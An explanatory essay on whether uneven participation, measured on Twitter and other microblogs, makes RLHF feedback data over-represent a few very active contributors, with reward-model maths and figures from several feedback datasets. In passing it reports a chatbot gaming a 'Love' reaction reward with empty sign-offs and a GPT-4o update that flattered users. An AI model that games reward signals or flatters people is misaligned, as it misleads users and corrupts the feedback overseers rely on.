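# Skewed participation on microblogs and the over-representation of active users in AI feedback data

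## Background: how human feedback trains an AI system, and the argument from Twitter

Participation inequality means that some members of a group contribute much more than others to a shared output. *Inside Twitter* (2009), a study of 11.5 million Twitter accounts by the social media analytics company Sysomos, found that 10% of users accounted for 86% of all activity. AI companies train their systems partly on people's judgements of the systems' answers, and some people give far more of these judgements than others. If this data is as uneven as activity on Twitter was, a small, very active minority may be shaping how an AI system answers everyone else.

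### From judgements to a trained system

Developers usually use human judgements to train an AI system through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. First, developers take a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, and train it on examples until it answers questions instead of merely continuing them. Second, they collect comparisons from people, called contributors. Each comparison records one contributor's judgement that one answer is better than another. The developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. Third, the system writes answers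 to many questions, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Training uses comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. The last step uses the reward model because it needs scores for more answers than people could read. The contributors therefore take no part in that step, and their preferences affect the system only through the reward model's scores.

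The classic example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote model answers for about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types) and ranked the system's own answers to prompts from a set of about 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, and so yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. In the final step, the system practised on another 31,000 prompts without human involvement. It was penalised for moving too far from its starting point, because a system optimised too hard for a reward model's score will produce answers that score well but are not good.

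Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but had not been trained on human feedback. By this measure, the work of forty people mattered more than a hundredfold difference in size, which is a good reason to care who those people are.

Since 2022, RLHF has become one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers can often use a program to check a system's answers and reward the correct ones, and AI models now supply some of the comparisons that people used to make. There is no public information on how the newest systems divide the work between human and AI judges. But Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and its main use is in judging tone, style, and what counts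 as helpful, where no answer key exists.

### The formula and the loss

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of pairwise contests. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The chance that a judge prefers A is then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = s(A) − s(B).

The chance depends only on the gap d between the two scores, so adding 100 to both does not change it. A gap of zero gives a 50% chance, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%.

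Suppose someone asks how to sleep better. Answer A is a short paragraph, and answer B is a long list with headings. A half-trained reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so by the formula, the chance that a judge prefers the paragraph is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 69%.

Now a contributor reads both and picks one. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the contributor's actual choice:

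loss = −ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer).

If the contributor picks the paragraph, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the contributor picks the list, it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Training then adjusts the two scores in favour of the contributor's choice, and adjusts them more when that choice was less expected. The strength of the adjustment to the gap between the scores equals one minus the probability of the choice, so it is 0.31 if the contributor picks the paragraph and 0.69 if they pick the list.

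A real dataset has many thousands of comparisons, and the loss for the whole of it is the plain average:

L = −(1/N) × [ln P₁ + ln P₂ + … + ln P_N],

where N is the number of comparisons and each P is the probability that the formula gave to the answer chosen in that comparison. There is one term per comparison. There is no term per person, and no symbol anywhere in the expression for who did the choosing. Take ten comparisons with ten verdicts. Perhaps ten contributors gave one each, or perhaps one contributor gave nine and another gave the last. The loss is the same to the last decimal place, and so is the reward model that comes out of it. (Where contributors disagree, the scores settle on a compromise that depends on how many comparisons fall on each side.)

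Developers know that a plain average lets whatever is plentiful dominate, and they correct for it in other places. Ouyang and colleagues divided the loss for each prompt by its number of comparisons. They did this because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the comparisons together, but the division also stops a prompt with 36 comparisons from outweighing a prompt with six. They also accepted at most 200 prompts from any one user, which limits how much one person can ask but not how much one person can judge. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes Meta's recipe for the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, caps each character at 3% of the conversations in the training data, however popular it is, to prevent over-representation. The published list of constraints also covers language, region and length of conversation, but includes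 no cap per user.

### Who gives the feedback

The people behind the comparisons come from three places, and they work under quite different conditions.

Paid workers produce the data for the most popular systems, usually through specialist vendors. Lambert says a typical contract runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and a smaller one costs around $500,000. The buyer writes long instructions about what to favour, so the judgements are partly the worker's and partly the company's. OpenAI's 40 contractors for InstructGPT had passed a screening test, and most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues found that two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time, so the answer recorded as better must often have depended on who was judging.

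Unpaid volunteers also give judgements, and the best-known place they do so is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models, read both answers and vote for one or declare a tie. The votes serve mainly to rank models, but they have the same form as paid comparisons, so a developer can fit a reward model to them in the same way.

Feedback also comes from people using a deployed product for their own purposes. Sometimes they are shown two answers and can choose the better one, as in ChatGPT. The image generator Midjourney offers several pictures for each request, and the company trains on the user's choice. More often, users can only click a button, such as a thumbs up, thumbs down or heart.

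A button press rates one answer rather than comparing two, so developers fit a different kind of reward model, one that predicts how likely an answer is to get the press. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this with the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's AI chatbot. Users gave it to roughly one message in a thousand, which is too rare to learn from easily, so the team built a training set of a million messages in which one in ten had a heart. The loss again has one term per message rather than one per person. When the team gave the resulting score substantial weight in training, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety, the rate of Love reactions rose by 28% in a live test. The chatbot also learned to sign off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which collected hearts without helping anyone. Very sparse feedback can therefore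 change the behavior of a widely used product, though a rise in hearts is weak evidence that users were better served.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. The company thought several changes had combined to cause the problem, and that the thumbs data had probably made it worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It did not discuss whether a few very active users had supplied most of the ratings.

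Many systems mix these sources. Nie and colleagues made trained annotators' comparisons their main signal because they considered user behaviour noisy. They also predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting, but used those predictions only to help select training examples. The most important factor for the comparison with Twitter is who decides how much each person contributes. Employers and vendors have a large say in how much paid workers contribute. Volunteers on Arena and ChatGPT users with a thumbs-up button give as many judgements as they like, just as people on Twitter post as much as they like, and on most days most people may contribute nothing.

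### The argument

Worries about whose preferences RLHF captures are older than any comparison with microblogs. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, drew up a list of things that practitioners take for granted without arguing for them. Two of these are that a single model can represent many people's preferences by aggregating them, and that the process extracts those preferences uniformly. Lambert and colleagues also asked how many people it takes to represent a population, and left the question open. The argument from Twitter gives a specific reason to doubt the uniformity. It runs as follows:

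1. A small minority produces most of the activity on microblogs.
2. A small minority gives most of the feedback data, in the same way.
3. This active minority prefers different answers from everyone else.
4. A reward model counts comparisons and not people.

Therefore the reward model learns the minority's preferences, and so does the AI system that trains on its scores.

The premise about microblogs serves only to make the premise about feedback plausible. People choose how much to post online and how much to judge, so what is true of posting may be true of judging. Anyone who had the number of comparisons from each contributor could measure participation directly, without relying on Twitter. The argument also needs the premise about different preferences, because if the active minority liked exactly the same answers as everyone else, it could supply nearly all of the data without changing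 the reward model. Finally, it needs the premise about counting, because the busiest contributors would not have more influence on the scores if the training method gave each person equal weight.

The conclusion can also be read strongly, to mean that the reward model scores answers as if the minority were the only users, or weakly, to mean that its scores only lean towards the minority, by an amount that someone would have to work out.

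Three of the premises are empirical. They concern how unevenly people post, how unevenly they give feedback, and whether the most active contributors want different things. The answers may differ between datasets, such as one from 40 paid contractors and one from a public voting site. The premise that a reward model counts comparisons is mathematical. It follows from the form of the loss, regardless of who the contributors are or what they prefer, but it no longer applies if a developer changes the loss by adding a weight for each person.

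## How unequal posting on microblogs is

The most direct measure of participation inequality is the top share, the fraction of all output that comes from the most active people, such as the top 10%. In June 2009, Sysomos reported that the busiest 5% of Twitter accounts produced 75% of all activity, the busiest 10% produced 86%, and the busiest 30% produced 97.4%. It also found that 21% of accounts had never posted.

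Numbers like these often appear alongside the "1% rule", a rule of thumb that the bloggers Ben McConnell and Jackie Huba named in 2006. It holds that about 1% of the people in an online community create something and the other 99% only read. The rule is about how many people contribute, not how the contributors divide the work. In 2009, 79% of the Twitter accounts in the Sysomos data had posted at least once, far more than the rule's 1%.

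### Weaknesses of the Sysomos figures

Sysomos described its method in a single paragraph, without explaining how it chose the accounts, which months it covered, or what it counted as activity. The report also carelessly gives 85.3% both as the share of users who post less than once a day and, later, as the share who have posted no updates at all. The second figure cannot be right if only 21% had never posted. Even the 21% is uncertain, because *Twitter Data Analysis* (October 2009) reports that 38% of users had never tweeted.

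The accounts had also had very different amounts of time to post. According to Social Media Today, almost three quarters of Twitter's users had joined in the first five months of 2009. If "activity" means everything an account has ever posted, older accounts count as more active even if they post no more often. If three quarters of accounts were ten weeks old, the rest were sixty weeks old, and every account posted once a day, the top 10% would have 27% of the posts. So unequal age could explain part of the 86%, but far from all of it.

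Some of the busiest accounts were not people. Kerr (2009), in *Most active Twitter users are bots*, described a follow-up study in which Sysomos looked more closely at the top 5%. It attributed 32% of their tweets to bots, automated accounts that posted things like hotel deals, news and weather. That is about a quarter of all tweets on the site. Removing them, and assuming that they came from a small number of accounts, would lower the share of the top 5% from 75% to 67%, and the share of the top 10% from 86% to 82%. Sysomos thought the true proportion was probably higher, because it had counted only bots that posted more than 150 times a day. (It is hard to square that threshold with its list of top posters, where Fox News comes first with 136 tweets a day.)

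### Other counts of Twitter activity

A Harvard study from the same month, *New Twitter Research* (Heil and Piskorski, 2009), analysed a sample of 300,542 users and reached almost the same result. Lafsky's *Do Ten Percent of Twitter-ers Send Ninety Percent of Tweets?* reports that ten percent of users did send ninety percent of tweets, and quotes the researchers' finding that the median user had tweeted only once, ever, which is a lifetime count. The Christian Science Monitor's *Harvard study* (2009) instead describes the data as users' activity in May 2009. The difference matters because lifetime totals favour old accounts much more than a single month's tweets do.

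The Harvard researchers thought Twitter was unusual. On a typical social network, the top 10% of users produced 30% of the content, and on Wikipedia the top 15% of editors made 90% of the edits. A day later, Webster (2009) replied in *Nobody Tweets–But Isn't That Normal?* that Twitter was closer to blogging than to a social network, and that only 8% of people who knew about blogs blogged regularly. He had a point about the comparison, but his 8% figure measures how many people blog, not how much each of them writes, so it cannot show that blogging was equally concentrated.

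The best-designed of these studies, *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (Wojcik and Hughes, 2019), came ten years later from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Wojcik and Hughes asked Twitter users from a randomly sampled panel for their account names, then looked up how much each account had posted. After they removed accounts belonging to institutions and products, 2,791 adults remained. The most active 10% had written 80% of the tweets. The median member of that group posted 138 times a month, and the median member of the other 90% posted twice. This is good evidence that the skew does not depend on companies, abandoned accounts or news feeds, although a quarter of the most active group had at some point let automated tools post for them.

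Pew Research Center's later figures are higher. *Differences in How Democrats and Republicans Behave on Twitter* (2020) reports that the top 10% of users wrote 92% of tweets over ten months. This doesn't necessarily mean that posting had become less equal, because the 2020 sample left out private accounts. *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* reports that the top 25% wrote 97% over three months of 2021. *How U.S. adults on Twitter use the site* (2023) reports that the top 20% wrote 98% in the months after Elon Musk bought the company.

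Interpolating between the Sysomos figures gives about 95% of posts for the top 25% of accounts in 2009, and about 93% for the top 20%. When the same top shares are compared, posting by American adults in the 2020s looks slightly more concentrated than posting by all accounts did in 2009. But the last two Pew samples had fewer than a thousand public accounts each, so a few very active people could have shifted the results.

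The most active users are also mostly the same from one year to the next. Pew Research Center found that 80% of the most active fifth in early 2022 were still in that group after the sale, even though their average output had fallen by about a quarter. So the skew reflects lasting differences between people, not just who had a busy month.

### The Gini coefficient and the effective number of contributors

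The Gini coefficient summarises a whole distribution in a number between 0 and 1, whereas a top share describes only one point in it. It is the average difference in output between two people picked at random, where the same person can be picked twice, divided by twice the mean output. If ten people write one post each, the Gini coefficient is 0. If one of them writes all ten posts, it is 0.9, and with a single person still writing everything, it approaches 1 as the group grows.

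The three top shares from Sysomos imply a Gini coefficient of at least 0.87. At that level the measure becomes less informative, because very different distributions all score close to 1. Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, dealt with this by taking the logarithm of each person's count plus one before computing the coefficient. Many of their distributions still scored close to 1, so a few extreme accounts could not have been the only cause. On the discussion site Reddit, the Gini coefficient for comments rises with the number of users in a community and levels off in the largest ones (*Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities*, 2025). Some Reddit accounts posted around ten million comments a month, or about four every second, so bots remain a problem when measuring how much people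 post.

For the argument about AI feedback, the most useful measure is the effective number of contributors. It is the number of equally active people who would give the same concentration, and it equals one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²),

where each s is one person's fraction of the total. If 1,000 people contribute equally, each share is 0.001, the squares add up to 0.001, and the effective number is 1,000. Now let 100 of them produce 86% of the output and the other 900 produce 14%, with equal shares inside each group. The effective number falls to 135. But suppose that one person produces 50% of the output, the other 99 in the top group produce 36%, and the remaining 900 still produce 14%. The top 10% have exactly the same share as before, 86%, and the effective number is 4.

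We can therefore tell little from a top share about whether the output comes from a broad minority or a handful of individuals. For Twitter in 2009, the published figures imply only that the 11.5 million accounts were equivalent to at most about a million equally active ones, and the true number could be far smaller.

### The power law

Researchers often describe this kind of skew with a power law, also called a Pareto distribution. The fraction of people with more than x posts is proportional to x^(−a), so each doubling of x divides that fraction by 2^a. When a is smaller, the fraction shrinks more slowly and the busiest people write a larger share of all posts.

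The top share follows from a. Suppose that the least active person has one post. The fraction of people with more than x posts is p = x^(−a). Adding up everything those people wrote gives x^(1−a) of the total, provided that a is greater than 1. Since x = p^(−1/a), the share of the most active fraction p is

share = p^(1 − 1/a).

We can also calculate a from a known top share. Sysomos found that the top 10% of accounts produced 86% of the activity, which gives a value of about 1.07. Its other two figures give different values, 1.11 for the top 5% (75% of activity) and 1.02 for the top 30% (97.4%), so activity on Twitter didn't follow a single power law. The curve that fits the top 5% would leave 11% of the activity to the least active 70% of accounts, but they produced only 2.6%. Part of the reason is that 21% of accounts had never posted, while a power law assigns some activity to every account.

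A power law is still a reasonable rough description. Pecile and colleagues split data from X (formerly Twitter), YouTube and Gab, a lightly moderated rival of X, into five-day windows and fitted a power law and an exponential curve to each. The power law fit better in almost all cases than the exponential, which would make very active users extremely rare. They compared only these two curves, so another heavy-tailed distribution might fit even better. They also found that concentration was fairly stable over time within each dataset, though their X data covers only 2019 to 2023.

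The clearest result from a newer platform looks quite different from Twitter's. *The Dawn of Decentralized Social Media* (Samieyan Sahneh, Nogara and colleagues, 2024) studied Bluesky, a microblog that opened to the public in February 2024. It fitted a power law to the number of original posts per account on 4 March 2024 and found an exponent of 2.53. This exponent describes the density (the fraction of accounts with exactly x posts), which falls faster than the fraction with more than x, so the matching value of a is one lower, 1.53. With this value, the formula gives the top 10% of accounts only 45% of the posts. On other days the density exponent ranged from 2.50 to 2.71, which puts the top 10%'s share between 46% and 38%.

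Posting on Threads, Meta's microblog, may have been similarly unequal in its early days. In *The Emergence of Threads* (2024), the busiest 1% of accounts seem to have written about 21% of the posts, close to the figure of about 20% that the formula gives with Bluesky's value of a.

### What the denominator and the time window do

These figures are not enough to conclude that posting is much more equal on Bluesky than it was on Twitter. The Bluesky figure covers one day and leaves out replies, reposts and everyone who posted nothing that day, whereas the Sysomos figure for Twitter includes people who had never posted.

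How unequal posting looks on a microblog depends on which accounts are counted. *Reality Check for the Chinese Microblog Space* (Fu and Chau, 2013) examined a random sample of 29,998 accounts on Weibo, a Chinese microblog, and found that 57.4% were empty. Among the 12,774 that had posted something, 86.9% wrote no original post during the week of the study, and 4.8% wrote about 80% of the original posts. That 4.8% is about 610 accounts, which make up 2% of the whole sample but about 37% of the accounts that wrote an original post that week.

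A short window can raise or lower the top users' share of posts, depending on who is in the denominator. If it includes everyone with an account, a short window raises the share, because most people will not have posted yet. In the Weibo study, 13% of the accounts that had ever posted wrote all of that week's original posts. Over a year, some of the other 87% would have written something, so the share of the top 13% would have been lower. If the denominator includes only people who posted during the window, a short window tends to lower the top share, because most of them will have posted once or twice and the heaviest users will have had little time to post much more. Pecile and colleagues suggested that this is why posting sometimes looked less skewed in their five-day windows than the likes and replies that posts received.

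When everyone in a dataset has posted at least once, this limits the share of posts that the most active users can have written. *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (2026) covers 15,767 posts by 8,148 users in about a week of March 2026. The least active 90% must have written at least one post each, or at least 7,333 in all, so the most active 10% cannot have written more than 53% of the posts. The top 10% by engagement received 96% of all reactions to the posts. Reading that figure as a share of posts would wrongly suggest that a small elite did nearly all the posting.

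Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues (2023), in *Just Another Day on Twitter*, collected all 375 million tweets from 24 hours in September 2022 and reported that 0.44% of the 40.2 million accounts active that day wrote half of them. But their concentration figures conflict with Twitter's posting limit and with each other. They imply that fewer than 100 accounts wrote about 3.5 million tweets, which is more than 35,000 each, when the limit was 2,400 a day. One group in their table wrote a quarter of all the tweets at 11 to 39 per account, which would take at least 2.4 million accounts, but the percentages leave room for only about half a million. The totals are more useful, and give an average of 9.3 tweets per account, which limits the top 10% of accounts to at most 90% of the tweets.

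X has become harder to measure well since then. *Comparing User Activity on X and Mastodon* (Hironaka, Yoshida and Shudo, 2025) used a Twitter data feed that carried only 1% of posts, and the researchers lost access to it in June 2023. A 1% sample also distorts the count of users in the denominator, because someone who posts ten times has less than a 10% chance of appearing in it, while someone who posts a thousand times is almost certain to appear.

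Researchers now often study narrower groups. *The Community Archive* (2026) contains 5.4 million posts from 244 people who donated their posting histories, an average of 22,000 posts each, so it has hardly any casual users. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) covers Community Notes, X's system for volunteers to add context to misleading posts. The top 1% of authors wrote 28% of the notes, and the Gini coefficient was 0.68.

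Solving the formula for a puts all these results on one rough scale, where lower values mean more concentration.

| Source | Accounts counted | Top share | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults, after October 2022 | 20% wrote 98% | 1.01 |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, three months of 2021 | 25% wrote 97% | 1.02 |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, ten months to September 2020 | 10% wrote 92% | 1.04 |
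| Heil and Piskorski | Sample of Twitter users, 2009 | 10% wrote about 90% | 1.05 |
| Sysomos | All accounts, 2009 | 10% produced 86% | 1.07 |
| Fu and Chau | Weibo accounts that had ever posted, one week | 4.8% wrote about 80% | 1.08 |
| Wojcik and Hughes | US adults, public and private accounts | 10% wrote 80% | 1.11 |
| *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* | Authors of notes on X | 10% wrote 58% | 1.31 |
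| *The Community Archive* | 244 donors | 20% wrote 64% | 1.38 |
| Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues | Bluesky accounts that posted that day | 10% would write 45% | 1.53 |

The values of a range from 1.01 to 1.11 in the first seven rows, which include people who posted nothing in the period or hardly ever post. They range from 1.31 to 1.53 in the last three, which include only active contributors. The gap follows who is counted more closely than it follows the platform or the year, but the platforms also differ, so who is counted may not explain the whole gap.

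The premise about microblogs is therefore true, and 86% is a fair figure for the top 10%'s share of posts across all accounts over a long period. A feedback dataset contains only people who gave at least one comparison, so it should be compared with a figure that excludes accounts that never posted. Leaving out those accounts, which were 21% of the Sysomos data, lowers the top 10%'s share to roughly 82%. For a dataset collected over a few days, the Bluesky figure of 45% may be a better comparison.

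## Whether feedback data is as concentrated as posting

The argument from Twitter also assumes that a small minority gives most of the feedback. Checking this requires a count of each contributor's judgements, which few feedback datasets include. Among those that do, the most concentrated is about as lopsided as Twitter and was made by paid workers. The least concentrated comes from a public voting site, where regulars give a much smaller share of the feedback.

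### Paid workers

The clearest figure for paid work comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The AI company Anthropic invited American workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to chat with its models. At each turn, the worker saw two answers and picked the more helpful one, or the more harmful one if the task was to provoke bad behaviour. About 20 workers produced about 80% of the data.

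The total number of workers is less clear. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists 143 users for Anthropic's dataset, but that is also exactly the number of workers who answered Anthropic's demographic survey, so the true total may be higher. If the total was 143, the busiest 14% of workers gave 80% of the data. The power-law formula then puts *a* at about 1.13, close to the 1.11 for American adults on Twitter in 2019. If there were more workers, the data was even more concentrated.

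The inequality began with people choosing how much to work, much as Twitter users choose how much to post, but Anthropic then added to it. The company reviewed only its most prolific workers, judged how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, and put the best on a list of "select" workers, who regularly received high-priority tasks. Workers outside the list mostly received tasks of the provoking kind, and less regularly.

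The way Anthropic paid people probably mattered as well. The select group had about 30 members. Roughly half came from Mechanical Turk, which paid them per task, and the rest came from Upwork, a freelancing site where Anthropic could easily pay by the hour. In a typical week the Mechanical Turk workers gave 80–85% of the group's comparisons, so on average each gave four to six times as many as an Upwork worker. Bai and colleagues explain that the Mechanical Turk workers tended to take on more work and that their pay encouraged quick conversations. Nobody assigned workers to the two sites at random, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people who use them. Still, it suggests that an employer could get a more even dataset by changing how it pays workers.

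Anthropic also mostly let the workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, gave every comparison equal weight, and did not remove workers for disagreeing with others. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, its researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. If the top 20 workers kept their 80% share across the full dataset of about 162,000 comparisons, they made an average of about 6,500 each.

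Ouyang and colleagues did not report how much work each of InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors did. If the work had been split equally, each would have handled about 825 prompts. With so few people, the share done by the top 10% hardly matters, since that group would be four contractors. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method aligned the system to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and OpenAI's researchers.

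The two companies also differed in who wrote the prompts. OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to prompts from its customers. Anthropic's workers wrote their own prompts in each conversation and then judged the replies, so a worker who gave 4% of the comparisons also chose the subject of about 4% of them. In a dataset like Anthropic's, the most active workers have more than their share of influence over both the subjects the reward model learns about and the answers it learns to prefer.

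### Volunteers

OpenAssistant was a project to build an open chatbot from volunteers' work. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 13,500 people took part. They wrote questions, played the part of the assistant, rated messages and ranked answers. Together they completed more than 625,000 tasks and left 461,292 quality ratings, or an average of about 46 tasks and 34 ratings per person.

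Contributions per user varied widely around the average. Kilcher and colleagues plotted them and warned that a small number of "power users" had supplied a significant proportion of the data, which probably over-represented those users' values and interests. They didn't quantify that proportion. They also suspected that some people had used automated tools to enter data, so OpenAssistant may have had a bot problem like Twitter's.

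The project's website encouraged volunteers to do a lot by giving them points for each task, levels to rise through, and daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. A large part of the points depended on how other volunteers received the work, and people could lose points for spam, but anyone whose work was acceptable could always move up by doing more. OpenAssistant is therefore weak evidence of how unevenly people give feedback without points or leaderboards.

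The project's ranking method, however, limited the influence of its most active volunteers. Several volunteers ranked each set of answers, and the project merged their rankings with a voting rule, a variant of Tideman's method. Each volunteer had only one ballot per set. A power user could still vote on a thousand sets while a casual volunteer voted on one, but could not decide the result of any set alone.

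### Public voting

The largest feedback dataset with a published figure for the most active users' share comes from Arena, a website where visitors vote between two unnamed models. To test whether voters had become harder to please, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, took the site's public log from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept only votes between models that had not changed over time. This left 1,260,967 votes from 398,059 voter identifiers. The most active 1% of identifiers, about 4,000, cast 22% of these votes, averaging 69 each, while the rest averaged 2.5.

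These figures also limit the top 10% to 72% of the votes. Every identifier in the data cast at least one vote, so the least active 90% must have cast at least 28%. Even this maximum is below the 82% for Twitter accounts that had posted at least once, and the true share is probably much lower. If votes follow a power law, the top 1%'s share of 22% implies that a is about 1.49 and that the top 10% cast about 47% of the votes. That is almost the same as the 45% estimated for a day of posting on Bluesky, although the Arena data covers more than fifteen months.

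(The 22% is a share of votes rather than of comparisons. About 19% of the votes were ties and another 17% said that both answers were bad, so only about 800,000 of them recorded one answer as better than the other.)

The main weakness of these figures is that they identify voters by network address, because Arena does not require people to log in. Someone who votes at home, at work and on a phone may appear as three light voters, which makes the data look more equal than it is. The opposite error may occur when people at a university or office share one address and appear as a single very heavy voter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but the log cannot be used to determine which error is larger.

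The choice of denominator matters as much here as it did for Twitter. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes on Arena, and Chiang and colleagues estimated that over a million people had visited the site by that March. Fewer than a tenth of visitors had voted, so the most active 10% cast all of the votes. By this measure, Arena is more unequal than Twitter. But many visitors came only to chat with a single model, which doesn't involve voting. The 47% figure is a better guide to who is behind a dataset.

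3D Arena, a website where people compare three-dimensional models that AI systems have generated from a picture, avoids the problem with identifiers because its users must log in. In *3D Arena*, Ebert (2025) counted 123,243 votes from 8,096 users, with a median of 8 votes per user and a mean of 15.2. About 62% of users had cast one to ten votes, 35% had cast 11 to 50, and 3.7% had cast more than 50. Ebert concluded that engagement was broad and not concentrated among a few "super voters".

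The published figures are too coarse to support this. The 3.7% of users with more than 50 votes are about 300 people, and given the numbers above, they could have cast anywhere from 12% to two thirds of the votes. If people in the lowest group averaged five votes and people in the middle group averaged 20, the 300 most active users cast about 34% of all votes. Voting would then be roughly as concentrated as on Arena and much less concentrated than posting on Twitter.

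The site also tried to remove dishonest voters, and flagged 31 accounts whose choices were extremely unlikely given how everyone else had voted. A test like this needs many votes from an account, so it can only catch the more active users. It also cannot distinguish a dishonest voter from an active user with sincere but very unusual taste.

### How many voices the data contains

The published figures for Anthropic and Arena are enough to put an upper limit on the effective number of contributors.

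Suppose that the 20 busiest workers in Anthropic's data each gave 4% of the comparisons. Their squared shares add up to 20 × 0.04², or 0.032. The other 20% of the data came from many people with small shares, whose squares add almost nothing, so the effective number is 1/0.032, or about 31. This is a maximum, because any inequality among the 20 lowers it. If one of them gave 20% of the data and the other 19 split 60% equally, the effective number would be about 17.

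For Arena, suppose that the top 1% of identifiers shared their 22% of the votes equally, and that everyone else shared the other 78% equally. Then

effective number = 1 / (0.22²/3,981 + 0.78²/394,078),

which is about 73,000. This too is a maximum, at least for identifiers. If every voter had used three addresses equally, the corresponding figure for people would be about 24,000.

| Dataset | Contributors | Published top share | Effective number, at most |
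|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Bai and colleagues | 143 or more | about 20 people gave about 80% | 31 |
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | about 40 | none | 40 |
| 3D Arena, Ebert | 8,096 | none | 5,600 |
| OpenAssistant, Kilcher and colleagues | over 13,500 | only in a chart | about 13,500 |
| Arena, Chen and colleagues | 398,059 identifiers | 1% cast 22% | 73,000 |

The maximum for 3D Arena comes from the most equal division of votes that fits its published figures. For InstructGPT and OpenAssistant, the maximum is the number of people, because no figures have been published on how they divided the work.

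These numbers differ mostly because of how many people took part, not how equally they contributed. If Arena's votes had been as unequal as activity on Twitter, with 10% of the identifiers casting 86% of them, the effective number could still have been as high as 54,000. Even if everyone had contributed equally, it would have been only 143 for Anthropic's 143 workers, and it would be only 40 for a company with 40 contractors.

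A small effective number can make feedback data unrepresentative by chance, even if the active people are no different from anyone else. Suppose half of a population always prefers short answers, half always prefers long ones, and a company hires its workers from that population at random. The share of comparisons that favour short answers will typically differ from 50% by about nine percentage points if the effective number is 31, but by about 0.2 points if it is 73,000. Collecting more comparisons from the same 31 people would not help, because the error comes from which people were hired.

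None of this makes Arena's voters representative. Tens of thousands of people can all come from the same part of society, and people who visit a website to compare chatbots are an unusual group. A high effective number of voters means that a handful of individuals didn't decide the result, but the active minority may still want something different from everyone else.

### From public votes to trained models

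The concentration of Arena's votes matters for AI systems mainly when developers train on them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such training. They trained three copies of a small language model from Cohere, where several of them work, on mixtures in which 0%, 30% and 70% of the examples came from Arena. They then compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult questions from Arena users. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%.

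The improvement did not carry over to other tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. So Arena data made the model better at writing answers that would do well on Arena, without making it more knowledgeable. The experiment is limited as evidence about feedback because the copies learned from examples rather than from a reward model, and another AI system, GPT-4o, judged the answers. The gain may therefore come more from the questions and answers in the data than from people's votes.

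Arena's voters also write their own questions, however, so if the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes, they also supplied about 22% of the questions. Singh and colleagues note that in one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. They also examined about 197,000 prompts that Cohere had received from the site over several months and found that about a fifth were copies or near-copies of others. Regular visitors putting their favourite test questions to one pair of models after another would produce such duplicates, but so would many different people asking the same popular riddle.

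Singh and colleagues estimated that two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Google, had received about 20% and 19% of all the data on Arena, because the site showed their models so often. They thought developers were probably using the data to improve their models but could not observe this directly.

### Feedback inside products

Companies with their own chatbots can collect far more feedback than Arena, from people using the product for their own purposes, but they have little control over how carefully these people choose. To address this, *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes that when users see two answers side by side, one should come from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's answer more often, while careless users will pick each about equally often. The company estimates how attentive each user is from their past choices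 and trains only on the choices of attentive users.

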